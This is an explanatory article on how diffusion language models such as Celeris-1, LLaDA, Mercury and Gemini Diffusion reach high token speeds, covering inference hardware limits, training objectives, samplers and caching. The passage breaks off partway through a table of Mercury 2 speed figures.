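# Celeris-1 and the Artificial Analysis speed ranking: how a diffusion language model became the fastest measured

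## What happened, and what the speed of a language model means

Celeris-1 is a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply, made by the San Francisco company Celeris. In August 2026, it ranked first for speed among comparable models on Artificial Analysis, a website that tests AI systems. It produced about 2,158 tokens per second, roughly twice as many as the next model. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word.

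Celeris is a new research lab with funding from Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to *Diffusion models are making the case that LLMs don't have to generate*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai. In its launch announcement of 27 July, Celeris (2026) said it focuses on building "ultra-fast LLMs" (large language models).

MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) reproduces the Artificial Analysis speeds of 87 models as of 7 June, some weeks before Celeris-1 came out. Inception's Mercury 2 led with 1,075 tokens per second, followed by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with 358. The tenth-place model managed 197. Unlike ordinary language models, Mercury 2 and Celeris-1 are diffusion models, which work on many tokens at once. The reason this helps so much lies in how ordinary models write and what a computer chip is doing while they write.

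### Tokens and forward passes

Before a model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and turns each into a number. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* notes that different models use different tokenizers. The same paragraph might be 500 tokens for one model and 550 for another, so tokens per second is only a rough guide to words per second.

The model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions using billions of fixed numbers (the weights) set during training. One complete run of the network over its input is called a forward pass. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind, produces one new token per pass, adds it to the text so far, and runs again. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes, which have to happen in order because each pass needs the token from the one before.

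Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, which gives the chip plenty of arithmetic to do at once. In decode, the model writes the answer one token per step, and the chip spends its time waiting for data from memory.

### Why memory sets the pace

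The weights of a large model do not fit in the small, very fast memory inside a graphics chip's processor. They are stored in separate memory next to it, and the processor has to fetch them again for every pass. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the chip uses the weights it loads for one token only once, and its arithmetic units then sit idle until the next load arrives.

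Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, quantified how memory bandwidth limits speed for a single request to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, running on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Generating each token requires moving about 13 gigabytes of data. The H100's memory delivers at most 3,350 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least about 3.9 milliseconds, which caps the speed at roughly 250 tokens per second.

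The measured speed was much lower. A pass took 14.8 milliseconds, which is about 67 tokens per second, or 27% of what the memory would allow. Part of the loss came from the overhead of starting the many small programs that make up a pass. When Chen recorded their sequence once and replayed it, the model ran about 26% faster. On the L4, a cheaper chip with memory less than a tenth as fast, the same model reached about 81% of the limit set by that chip's memory. So on the fastest chips, other delays keep a single request well below the memory limit.

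How much arithmetic goes unused? Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, one chip and short prompts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one occupies, B the memory's speed in bytes per second, b the number of requests the chip handles together, and C the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two. They are equal when b = p × C ÷ 2B. An H100 has a rated peak of roughly 990 trillion operations per second, so with two-byte weights they are equal at about 300 requests. An H100 serving one request at a time therefore uses about a three-hundredth of its arithmetic capacity.

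The usual remedy is batching, in which the server collects requests from many users and runs them through the network together, so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each request. Until the batch size b reaches the balance point, adding a request adds little time to each step. It adds some because each request has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must also read at every step. With long prompts, the caches can become larger than the weights.

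Batching does not make any single answer faster. A diffusion language model uses the spare arithmetic to fill in or correct many positions in the same answer in each pass. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) reports that Google's experimental diffusion model produces around 20 tokens per pass and roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100. Ma and Patterson list six recent trends that make language models harder to run. Diffusion is the only one that increases demand for computation and nothing else, and they consider computation relatively easy to supply.

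Nobody outside Celeris can repeat Chen's calculation for Celeris-1 because, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Celeris-1*, the company has not disclosed the model's size.

### One user's speed and a server's output

Because servers batch requests, "tokens per second" can mean two different things. One is the speed a single user sees once an answer has started, which SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI chips, defines in its glossary entry *Interactivity*. At 50 tokens per second, a new token arrives every 20 milliseconds. The other is the total a system produces for all its users, usually divided by the number of chips, which SemiAnalysis defines in *Throughput*. Throughput largely determines what a token costs to produce.

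Raising the speed for each user lowers the total output of each chip. In one set-up from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

Some operators go further and give a whole server to one request at a time. TileRT, a program for running autoregressive models at high speed, reached 494 tokens per second this way with GLM-5, a model of 744 billion weights, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The best conventional software had reached 256. An operator can use this method to increase speed without changing the model, if customers will pay for machines that handle fewer requests.

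Celeris-1's 2,158 is a speed for one request. "Throughput" can mean this kind of speed or the total output of a system handling many requests. When Hugging Face (2024), a site where developers share models, introduced the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, it used "throughput" for the rate at which a single endpoint (one company's hosted version of a model, which customers reach over the internet) produced tokens. MEO Advisors' list still uses the word this way. Artificial Analysis' *System Load Test (AA-SLT) Methodology*, which covers its newer hardware tests, separates "system output throughput" from "output speed per query".

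### From request to last token

Someone who sends a request waits twice, once for the answer to begin and once for it to finish. Three measures cover this:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the reply. It includes the trip over the network and the prefill, so a long prompt makes it longer.
- Output speed is the number of output tokens per second for one request. Artificial Analysis used to count only the time after the first token. Since 3 November 2026, under the current version of Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it counts the whole request.
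- End-to-end time is the wait between sending the request and receiving the last token.

In August the site counted speed from the first token. By that measure, a model running at 100 tokens per second writes a 500-token answer, or several paragraphs of English, in 5 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per second it takes half a second, and at 2,158 it takes 0.23 seconds.

Those times don't include the wait before the first token. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' company page, *Celeris*, listed Celeris-1 with 0.56 seconds to the first token and 1,538 tokens per second after it. At that speed, a 500-token answer took 0.89 seconds, including 0.33 seconds of writing. The comparison below uses the same 0.56-second wait for the other speeds.

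| Output speed after the first token | Time to write 500 tokens | Total time | Share spent on the opening wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 5.00 s | 5.56 s | 10% |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 0.50 s | 1.06 s | 53% |
| 1,538 tokens per second | 0.33 s | 0.89 s | 63% |
| 2,158 tokens per second | 0.23 s | 0.79 s | 71% |

For a 500-token answer, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens per second saves four and a half seconds. Going from 1,000 to 2,158, the size of Celeris-1's lead in August, saves about a quarter of a second. Another 0.56 seconds of the response time doesn't depend on output speed. Speed matters more for longer answers. A 5,000-token answer would take 5.6 seconds in all at 1,000 tokens per second and 2.9 seconds at 2,158.

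A person reading one short reply would hardly notice a quarter of a second, but the time adds up in programs that call a model many times in a row, which the Hugging Face post gave as a reason to measure speed. Twenty calls of 500 tokens, each waiting for the one before, would take 111 seconds at 100 tokens per second, 21 at 1,000 and 16 at 2,158. Of those 16 seconds, 11 would be spent waiting for replies to begin.

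### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out a long chain of intermediate thought before they answer. This tends to improve the answer but also delays it, because the model has to generate every token of that thought first. Even at 1,000 tokens per second, a model that wrote 2,000 tokens of thought would take two seconds to start its answer. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the time to first answer token, which includes the thinking.

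Celeris-1 is a non-reasoning model, which means it answers directly. Artificial Analysis compares non-reasoning models only with each other, and it compares those with private weights, such as Celeris-1, only with models in a similar price range. The word "comparable" in the August ranking refers to these limits.

### Who does the measuring

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, said in Latent Space's podcast episode *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that the idea came from a legal research assistant Hill-Smith was building in 2023. Each part of the assistant needed a model that was good enough without costing too much, but almost nobody was testing models independently, least of all for speed and price. The site opened in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 people.

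Artificial Analysis measures speed by sending requests to the same kind of endpoint that a paying developer would use and timing the responses. The results therefore reflect the network and the provider's other traffic as well as the model. They are not meant to show the maximum speed a chip or model could reach.

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and earns its money from subscriptions to data and reports, and from commissioned private tests. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists the cheaper subscription at $417 a month per user and states that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. However, the company does take money from the industry it ranks, since some customers for its private tests are companies that build AI, and it offers "launch support" to model labs.

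The founders' main safeguard against being fooled is what they call a mystery shopper policy. They run the same tests through accounts that do not carry the company's name, to catch any provider that treats the known account better. Hill-Smith said that no lab had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors cannot cheat. The policy does less to address the company's own commercial ties, on which readers have to take the company's word.

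Artificial Analysis says that thousands of enterprises consult its site every day, and that the Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve, the OECD and Reuters have cited it publicly, as have Google, Meta and other companies whose models it tests. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models on servers, advertised its position on the leaderboard in the title of a 2026 post about its latest improvements. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that labs aim for whatever the site measures, and that scores on a test can then rise without the models becoming better in general.

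## 2021 to 2025: how diffusion came to produce text

Researchers first used diffusion successfully to make images. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a neural network learns to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Every part of the picture develops at once, so a larger picture does not necessarily need more runs.

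Adding noise to text is harder than adding it to images. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token such as "cat" cannot be changed slightly in the same sense. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers worked out which kinds of noise suit text, then built models large enough to be useful. This research explains how diffusion language models work in general, but Celeris has not published its method, and Celeris-1 may use different noise, training or ways of choosing tokens.

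### Noise for words

In 2021, *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces*, by Austin, Johnson and colleagues, described a general way to add noise to text, called D3PM. At each step, a table of probabilities sets each token's chance of changing into another. One table in the paper swaps tokens for others picked at random, and another favours swaps between tokens with related meanings. A third replaces tokens with a mask, a special symbol that serves as a blank. Masked tokens stay masked, so after enough steps the whole text is masked.

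The network receives the damaged text and predicts the original tokens. Because it predicts them directly, rather than a slightly less damaged version, it can skip steps when generating text. Austin and colleagues trained with 1,000 steps and tested generation with as few as 20. On text8, Wikipedia text split into single letters, masking worked better than the other kinds of noise they tried.

Masking also connects diffusion to older language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018 for analysing text, learned by filling in blanks in sentences, and Austin and colleagues showed that this amounts to diffusion with a single step. An autoregressive model can also be described as diffusion. Its noise process masks one token at a time, starting from the end, so reversing the process writes the text from the beginning. Seen this way, diffusion and autoregressive models differ mainly in how many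 tokens they restore per step and in what order.

Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, changed what the network learns. Their model, SEDD, estimates ratios: how many times more probable the text would be if one token were a different one. Ratios are easier to learn than probabilities, which have to add up to one over all the possibilities. An earlier attempt had trained a network on ratios using squared error, which did too little to rule out zero or negative estimates, although a ratio of probabilities is always positive. Lou and colleagues used a different measure, score entropy. For a true ratio r and an estimate s, it is

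s − r × log s + r × (log r − 1)

This is zero when s equals r and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero. Nobody knows the true ratios for real text, but Lou and colleagues proved that a version using only the known probabilities of the noise process leads to the same answer.

SEDD reduced perplexity by 25 to 75% compared with earlier diffusion models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 30 is equivalent, on average, to choosing each token from 30 equally likely options.

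Lou and colleagues also reported that SEDD could match the quality of samples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with 32 times fewer passes. The comparison favours SEDD because it used GPT-2 without the usual adjustments that steer it towards likely words. It also judged quality by generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the samples are to another model, an autoregressive one. Dieleman (2026) points out in *Continuous diffusion language models* that diffusion models can easily trade variety for apparent quality, and researchers have shown that generative perplexity is easy to game.

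*Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024), by Sahoo and colleagues, dropped every kind of noise except masking, because masking had consistently given the best results. This made the mathematics much simpler, and their model, MDLM, did not need ratios. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes MDLM's training objective as a weighted average of ordinary fill-in-the-blank losses.

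*Block Diffusion* (Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) compared these models and its own block-by-block design on the One Billion Word dataset of English sentences. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the true perplexities may be somewhat lower.

| Model | Year | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| D3PM, with masking | 2021 | 82.3 |
| SEDD | 2023 | 32.7 |
| MDLM | 2024 | 31.8 |
| Block diffusion, 16 tokens per block | 2025 | 30.6 |
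| Block diffusion, 4 tokens per block | 2025 | 28.2 |
| Autoregressive model | | 22.8 |

Most of the improvement came between 2021 and 2023. These diffusion models were all small research models, and the ones that scored closest to an autoregressive model did so by becoming more like one.

### Training on blanks

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, took masking to the size of a small modern chatbot. Their model, LLaDA, has 8 billion weights and learned from 2.3 trillion tokens. Its training repeats four steps:

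1. Take a stretch of text and pick a number t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Mask each token with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.3, about 30% of the tokens become blanks.
3. Run the network once. For every blank it gives a probability to each token in the vocabulary, using the visible text on both sides.
4. Calculate the loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were, and adjust the weights to lower it.

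The loss is

L = − average of [ (1 ÷ t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | masked text) ]

The sum runs over the masked positions only, and xᵢ is the token that originally stood at position i. To compute the loss, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each correct token, adds these up over the masked positions, divides by the share of text that was masked, and averages over many texts and many values of t. The minus sign makes the loss positive, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

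Suppose a ten-token sentence has t = 0.3 and three blanks, and the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the penalty grows as the probability of the correct token falls. They add up to 3.10, and dividing by 0.3 gives 10.3. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that the division makes up for the number of blanks. Without it, heavily masked texts would dominate the average because they have more blanks.

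BERT always masked the same share of the text, but LLaDA has to train at every level of masking, because generation starts with nothing but blanks and ends with none. Combining a random t with the factor 1 ÷ t also makes the loss an upper bound on the negative log probability that the model gives to real text, so lowering the loss pushes the model towards generating text like its training data.

This kind of training makes less use of each text than autoregressive training, which learns from every token. With t spread evenly between 0 and 1, only half the tokens are blanks on average. Arriola and colleagues measured the effect with a diffusion model that produces one token at a time, which in theory has the same objective as an autoregressive model. Its perplexity was 25.6, against 22.9 for the autoregressive model. When they masked every token during training, the difference disappeared.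 At least some of the quality gap therefore came from noise in training, which better choices of t can reduce. For larger blocks, they found that avoiding extreme values of t helped, because a text with hardly any blanks is too easy and the network learns little from an entirely blank one beyond how common each token is.

To turn LLaDA into an assistant, Nie and colleagues trained it further on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs, masking only the responses. *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial model also trained with a weighted loss of this general form.

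Before that further training, LLaDA was roughly level with Meta's Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model trained on over six times as many tokens. LLaDA scored 65.9% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against Llama's 65.4%, and 70.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, against 53.1%. It scored lower on several common-sense tests. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 18 trillion tokens, was well ahead of both, with 74.2% on MMLU and 85.4% on GSM8K. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that gap and presents a new 8-billion-weight version, trained from scratch, that beat LLaDA and other earlier models of its type on average.

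### From blanks to an answer

To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of masks, say 512. The network predicts a token for every mask in a single pass, called a denoising step. The program keeps some of these predictions, turns the rest back into masks, and runs the network again on the partly completed answer. With 256 steps, the program keeps two new tokens per step, and later predictions can draw on all the tokens already kept. The answer can be shorter than 512 tokens because the model can also predict end-of-text markers, which the program then removes.

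The theory calls for choosing at random which predictions to keep. Nie and colleagues got better results by keeping the ones the network gave the highest probability. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's score from 52.3% to 64.7%.

The same rule lowered the assistant version's score from 72.0% to 12.9%. Its training examples had included many end-of-text markers as padding after short responses, so the network assigned these markers very high confidence and the program kept far too many of them. Splitting the answer into blocks of 32 tokens, and finishing each block before starting the next, raised the score to 73.8%.

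In this kind of model, a token the program has kept cannot change, even if later text shows it was a bad choice. Random-replacement noise avoids that restriction because the network trains on text in which any visible token might be wrong. Google's DiffusionGemma uses random replacement.

### How passes turn into speed

The speed of a diffusion model follows from two quantities:

tokens per second = tokens resolved per pass ÷ seconds per pass

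As an illustration, suppose an autoregressive model takes 5 milliseconds per pass, so it writes 200 tokens per second and needs 1.28 seconds for 256 tokens. Suppose a diffusion model of similar size takes 8 milliseconds per pass because it works on many positions at once. If it finishes the 256 tokens in 16 passes, it resolves 16 tokens per pass and writes 2,000 tokens per second.

| Passes for 256 tokens | Tokens per pass | Total time | Tokens per second |
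|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 2.05 s | 125 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.51 s | 500 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.13 s | 2,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.03 s | 8,000 |

The diffusion model must produce more than 1.6 tokens per pass to be faster than the autoregressive one. DiffusionGemma produces 20 tokens per pass and 1,500 tokens per second, so each pass takes about 13 milliseconds.

For LLaDA's main tests, Nie and colleagues set the number of passes equal to the length of the answer, as in the top row of this table. The results therefore showed that a diffusion model could be capable, but not that it could be fast. Khanna and colleagues make a similar criticism of SEDD, which reduced the number of passes without saving any time. Both the number of tokens per pass and the time per pass have to improve. The first depends on how many tokens the model can choose together without making mistakes, and the second depends heavily on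 whether it can reuse earlier computation.

### Why tokens chosen together can clash

When a diffusion model fills several blanks in one pass, it computes a separate list of probabilities for each blank and picks from each list independently. Suppose a sentence has two blanks for the name of a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The model should give "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first blank, and do the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. Even though these probabilities are correct, picking independently will produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

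Taking the most likely token at each position doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the probabilities are 40% for New York, 35% for Los Angeles and 25% for Los Alamos. "Los" is then the most likely first word, at 60%, and "York" is the most likely second word, at 40%. The result is "Los York", which has a probability of zero.

An autoregressive model avoids this because it picks the second word after the first. Better training would not remove the error from a masked diffusion model, since the probabilities in the example are already perfect. Tokens in natural language depend strongly on one another even when much of the surrounding text is visible, and *DiLaDiff* (2026) gives this as the reason diffusion models have not achieved their potential for parallel generation in practice. SEDD has the same limitation because its fast sampler updates every position independently within a step. Lou and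 colleagues proved only that it is the best possible sampler of that type.

The simplest remedy is to take more steps. If the program keeps only "Los" in the first pass, it uses "Los" to predict "Angeles" in the second. The extra steps give up some of the speed.

A confidence threshold limits the extra passes to text that needs them. Fast-dLLM, which Wu and colleagues released in May 2025 as an add-on for existing models such as LLaDA, keeps every token whose probability is above a set level. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026), if no token qualifies, it keeps the single most likely one, so every pass adds at least one token. With a threshold of 0.9, the program in the last example would keep only "Los" and run again. If an earlier sentence had named the city as Los Angeles, both words would pass the threshold, and the program could safely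 keep them together.

This works because near-certainty leaves little room for tokens to clash. If each of K tokens has at least a 99% chance of being right, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most K%, however they depend on one another. Fast-dLLM has a second rule that makes the limit depend on the number of tokens. It keeps the K most likely tokens, for the largest K that satisfies

(K + 1) × (1 − c) < γ

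where c is the probability of the least certain token among them and γ is a tolerance that the operator chooses. With γ at 0.5, the program could keep three tokens if the least certain had a probability of 0.9, and 48 if it had 0.99.

*Roll Out and Roll Back* (2026) describes another sampler, which limits the total uncertainty of the tokens kept in one pass. Under all these rules, predictable text takes fewer passes than surprising text, so the measured speed of a model that uses them depends partly on how predictable the requested answers are.

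### How many passes are enough

LLaDA's results show roughly how much accuracy parallel generation loses without such rules. The base model scored 70.7% on GSM8K when it used 1,024 passes for a 1,024-token answer, and 65.9% when it used 512 passes, or two tokens per pass. The score fell even though the program kept the tokens with the highest probabilities. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern on a programming test, where accuracy rose as the number of passes approached the length of the answer.

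The effect was far larger for SSD-LM, an earlier design that Arriola and colleagues used for comparison. SSD-LM generates blocks of 25 tokens from continuous noise. For texts of 1,024 tokens, its generative perplexity was 37.2 with about 40,000 passes and 281.3 with about 1,000. With about 1,000 passes, Arriola and colleagues' own model scored 33.4 using blocks of 16 tokens and 25.7 using blocks of 4, while an autoregressive model scored 14.1. Generative perplexity is a weak measure, but a rise from 37 to 281 is hard to explain by variety alone.

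Keeping a fixed number of tokens per pass is the crudest way to save passes, because the program must accept doubtful tokens in difficult passages and hold back obvious ones in easy passages. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* reports that Fast-dLLM uses thresholds and caching to gain a lot of speed with minimal loss of accuracy.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model to reproduce in a few passes what it, or another model, produces in many. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) applies this to masked diffusion. This is difficult because a model that fills all the blanks in a single pass still has to pick each token independently. Distillation cannot teach it to match "New" with "York" in that pass unless it stops producing one of the two cities.

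### Reusing past computation

Speed also depends on how long each pass takes. Almost all of these models are transformers, networks in which each token draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. For every token, the network computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers that the other tokens use. In an autoregressive model, a token draws only on the tokens before it, so its keys and values never change. The program computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache.

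That doesn't work for a model like LLaDA, in which every token draws on the text both before and after it. When the program fills in a blank near the end, the keys and values of the tokens at the beginning change too, including those of the prompt. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) gives this as the reason no such model can use an ordinary cache. The network has to process the entire text again in every pass.

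A long prompt can cancel the diffusion model's speed advantage, because each pass covers the full text. By Erdil's formula, when a pass covers more than about 300 tokens, an H100 spends more time on arithmetic than on reading the weights. For example, a diffusion model might answer a 10,000-token prompt with 256 tokens, written in 16 passes. Each pass takes about 34 times as long as reading the weights once, so the answer takes as long as about 550 readings of the weights. An autoregressive model needs the time of about 33 readings for the prompt and 256 for the answer, or roughly 290 in total. Under these idealised conditions, the diffusion model takes almost twice as long, even though it writes the answer in a sixteenth as many passes.

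Arriola and colleagues solved this by changing the model itself. Block diffusion divides the text into blocks and writes them from left to right, using diffusion only inside the current block. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the blocks, each depending on those before it:

log p(text) = Σ log p(block b | all earlier blocks)

Tokens attend only to their own block and earlier ones. Once a block is complete, its keys and values are final, and one more pass stores them in the cache. In the example, with eight blocks of 32 tokens and two denoising passes per block, the answer would take about 33 readings of the weights for the prompt, 16 for denoising and 8 for storing the blocks. The total of about 57 is a fifth of the autoregressive model's time.

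Blocks also remove the need to fix the answer's length in advance. Arriola and colleagues' model generated texts of up to 9,982 tokens, while SEDD could not go beyond the 1,024 it had trained on. Blocks reduce clashes between tokens too, because tokens in different blocks never have to be chosen at the same time.

Block size is a compromise between speed and perplexity. In Arriola and colleagues' tests, blocks of 4 tokens gave the best perplexity, but a model with blocks of that size can resolve at most 4 tokens per pass. They warned that small blocks might leave the model as slow as an autoregressive one. *Set Diffusion* (2026) also objects that each block has to be complete before the next can start, so a single difficult token delays every later block.

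Fast-dLLM adds approximate caching to models trained without blocks. *NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the procedure. At the start of each block, the network processes the entire text once and stores all the keys and values. In the simpler version, later passes reuse the stored keys and values for the prompt and the finished blocks, and recompute everything from the current block onwards. The faster version, dual cache, also reuses those for the masks after the current block, so each pass covers only the block itself. The stored values become slightly out of date as the program fills in blanks, and the full pass at the start of the next block refreshes them.

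How much this saves depends on the number of passes in each block. The example has only two, and one of them still has to cover the whole text. The answer would take about 280 readings of the weights, hardly better than the autoregressive model. With ten passes per block, nine would be short.

Models trained on blocks from the outset, or retrained to use them, don't need the approximation. Training them takes more computation because the network must process both a masked and a clean version of every text. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) estimates that this takes about twice the computation of earlier masked diffusion, and Arriola and colleagues kept it just under that. Developers can avoid most of this computation by converting a finished autoregressive model, which has become the more common approach, according to *MAGE* (2026). Bie,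 Cao and colleagues (2025) used such a conversion in *LLaDA2.0* to scale diffusion language models to 100 billion weights, more than ten times the size of the original LLaDA.

Caching also brings back some of the memory problem. *MAGE* finds that in block diffusion models, most of the time spent on attention now goes to reading the cache, and that this gets worse as the text gets longer. A 10,000-token prompt can slow a diffusion model down even when the network processes it only once.

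### The return of continuous noise

All the models so far are discrete, meaning they add noise by replacing whole tokens. A continuous diffusion model treats text more like an image. It adds noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that every language model uses to represent tokens, and learns to remove that noise. At the end, it converts each cleaned list back into a token, often by choosing the closest match.

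Dieleman, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on continuous models, traces this approach to Diffusion-LM in 2022. Several others followed that year, and then almost all new research switched to discrete noise. In May 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto found that their continuous model needed 64 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one to do equally well. That result may have been one cause of the switch, though Dieleman describes this explanation as speculative.

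Interest returned in the second half of 2025 with models that mixed the two kinds of noise, and many purely continuous ones followed in 2026. Dieleman thinks the main reason is the independence problem. A discrete model that fills every blank in one pass makes a separate random choice at each position. A continuous model makes its random choice at the start, when it draws the noise for the whole text, and the network can then work out all the tokens together. In principle, even a single pass can turn one pattern of noise into "New York" and another into "Los Angeles", with no pattern leading to "Los York".

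Researchers train flow maps, networks that turn noise into a finished result in one or a few passes instead of many small steps. Three groups adapted flow maps to text in early 2026. In practice, doing this in a single pass is still difficult for a network of limited size. Two 2026 papers, on the models RePlaid and LangFlow, argue that continuous diffusion now performs about as well as discrete diffusion, contrary to the earlier consensus.

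Dieleman does not expect discrete models to disappear. Researchers have found ways to distil them too, and some new designs use continuous diffusion inside each step of a masked model so that the tokens filled in together can be consistent with each other. There is still no standard way to compare the results. Perplexity is hard to calculate for many of these models, so their developers rely on generative perplexity. Dieleman considers better evaluation crucial for the field to be taken seriously.

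## February 2025 to July 2026: the first commercial diffusion models and their rivals

Some services already generated more than 1,000 tokens per second before anyone sold a diffusion language model, but they needed special chips. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, has noted fast services since 2024. In July 2024, the chip company Groq served a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights at 1,050 tokens per second. In August, a competitor, Cerebras, advertised 1,800 for a model of the same size, and Willison got 1,833 from its public demo. By October, Cerebras was running a 70-billion-weight Llama at 2,000 tokens per second.

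Diffusion models reached speeds on ordinary Nvidia chips similar to those of specialized chips, with somewhat lower output quality. Meanwhile, the specialized chips began running much larger models, and engineers made autoregressive models nearly as fast on standard hardware.

### Mercury Coder

Inception, whose founders came from Stanford, UCLA and Cornell, released Mercury Coder in February 2025. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, co-wrote SEDD with two others, and Mercury's methods extend that work. The model was built for programming and came in two sizes, Mini and Small. On H100 chips, Mini reached 1,109 tokens per second and Small reached 737.

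Artificial Analysis made these measurements using coding prompts of about 1,000 tokens and similarly long answers. Khanna and colleagues compared them with the firm's median speeds for other companies' models: 201 tokens per second for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 171 for Mistral's Codestral and 61 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inception ran Mercury on its own serving software, configured to maximize each user's speed, while the other figures came from whatever cloud services customers were using. The comparison is fair for a buyer, but it cannot show how much of the difference in speed came from diffusion and how much from the serving set-up.

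Inception's software also adjusts the balance between speed and quality depending on the load, so a busy period could in principle make the answers slower, slightly worse, or both.

How much quality Mercury gave up depended on the difficulty of the test. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, Mini scored 88% and Small 90%, level with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On the harder LiveCodeBench, they scored 17% and 25%, compared with 18% for Flash-Lite, 31% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 38% for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

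Programmers also compared Mini with other models on Copilot Arena, a platform where they choose between competing code completions. Mini tied for second place and was the fastest, with a delay of 0.25 seconds against Codestral's 0.31. Mini's output speed was more than six times Codestral's, but its completions arrived only a fifth sooner, presumably because generating a short completion takes up little of the delay.

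### Gemini Diffusion

Google showed an experimental preview of its own diffusion model in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* reports an average speed of 1,479 tokens per second, excluding an overhead of 0.84 seconds per request, and does not specify the chip. When Willison (2025) asked the preview to build a simulated chat app, it ran at 857 tokens per second. Brendan O'Donoghue, a researcher on the project, gave a speed of up to 2,000 tokens per second on programming tasks, including overhead, according to The Decoder's *Gemini Diffusion could be Google's most important I/O news*.

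The three figures do not necessarily conflict. At Google's 1,479 tokens per second plus 0.84 seconds of overhead, a 1,000-token answer takes 1.52 seconds, or about 660 tokens per second over the whole request, and a 5,000-token answer averages about 1,185. If Willison's figure includes the overhead, it matches the speed expected for an answer of about 1,700 tokens. O'Donoghue's 2,000 requires sampling well above the average speed, which is plausible for code because predictable text can take fewer passes.

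The quality comparison for Gemini Diffusion is more informative than Mercury's. According to AI Engineer (2026), which summarised a talk by O'Donoghue, the model branched off from the architecture of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the two have much in common apart from how they generate text. They scored about the same on most coding tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini Diffusion scored 40.4% and Flash-Lite 56.5%. On a multilingual knowledge test, their scores were 69.1% and 79.0%.

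In VentureBeat's *Beyond GPT architecture*, O'Donoghue also listed higher serving costs and a slightly longer wait for the first token as drawbacks. The wait is longer because this kind of diffusion model can't send anything until the whole sequence is ready, whereas an autoregressive model can send its first token as soon as it has one. The preview reached about 100,000 people, and Google then announced nothing further about it for a year.

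### Mercury 2 and a speed that would not stay put

Inception launched Mercury 2 on 24 February 2026 as the first diffusion model that reasons before it answers. In *Introducing Mercury 2*, Ermon reported a speed of 1,009 tokens per second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The model cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens.

Artificial Analysis also tested the model, and several websites copied its results at different times. Together, these second-hand copies give a rough history, though LabIndex's *Mercury (Diffusion LLM)* is undated.

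| Date | Tokens per second | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | 1,009 | Inception's own claim |
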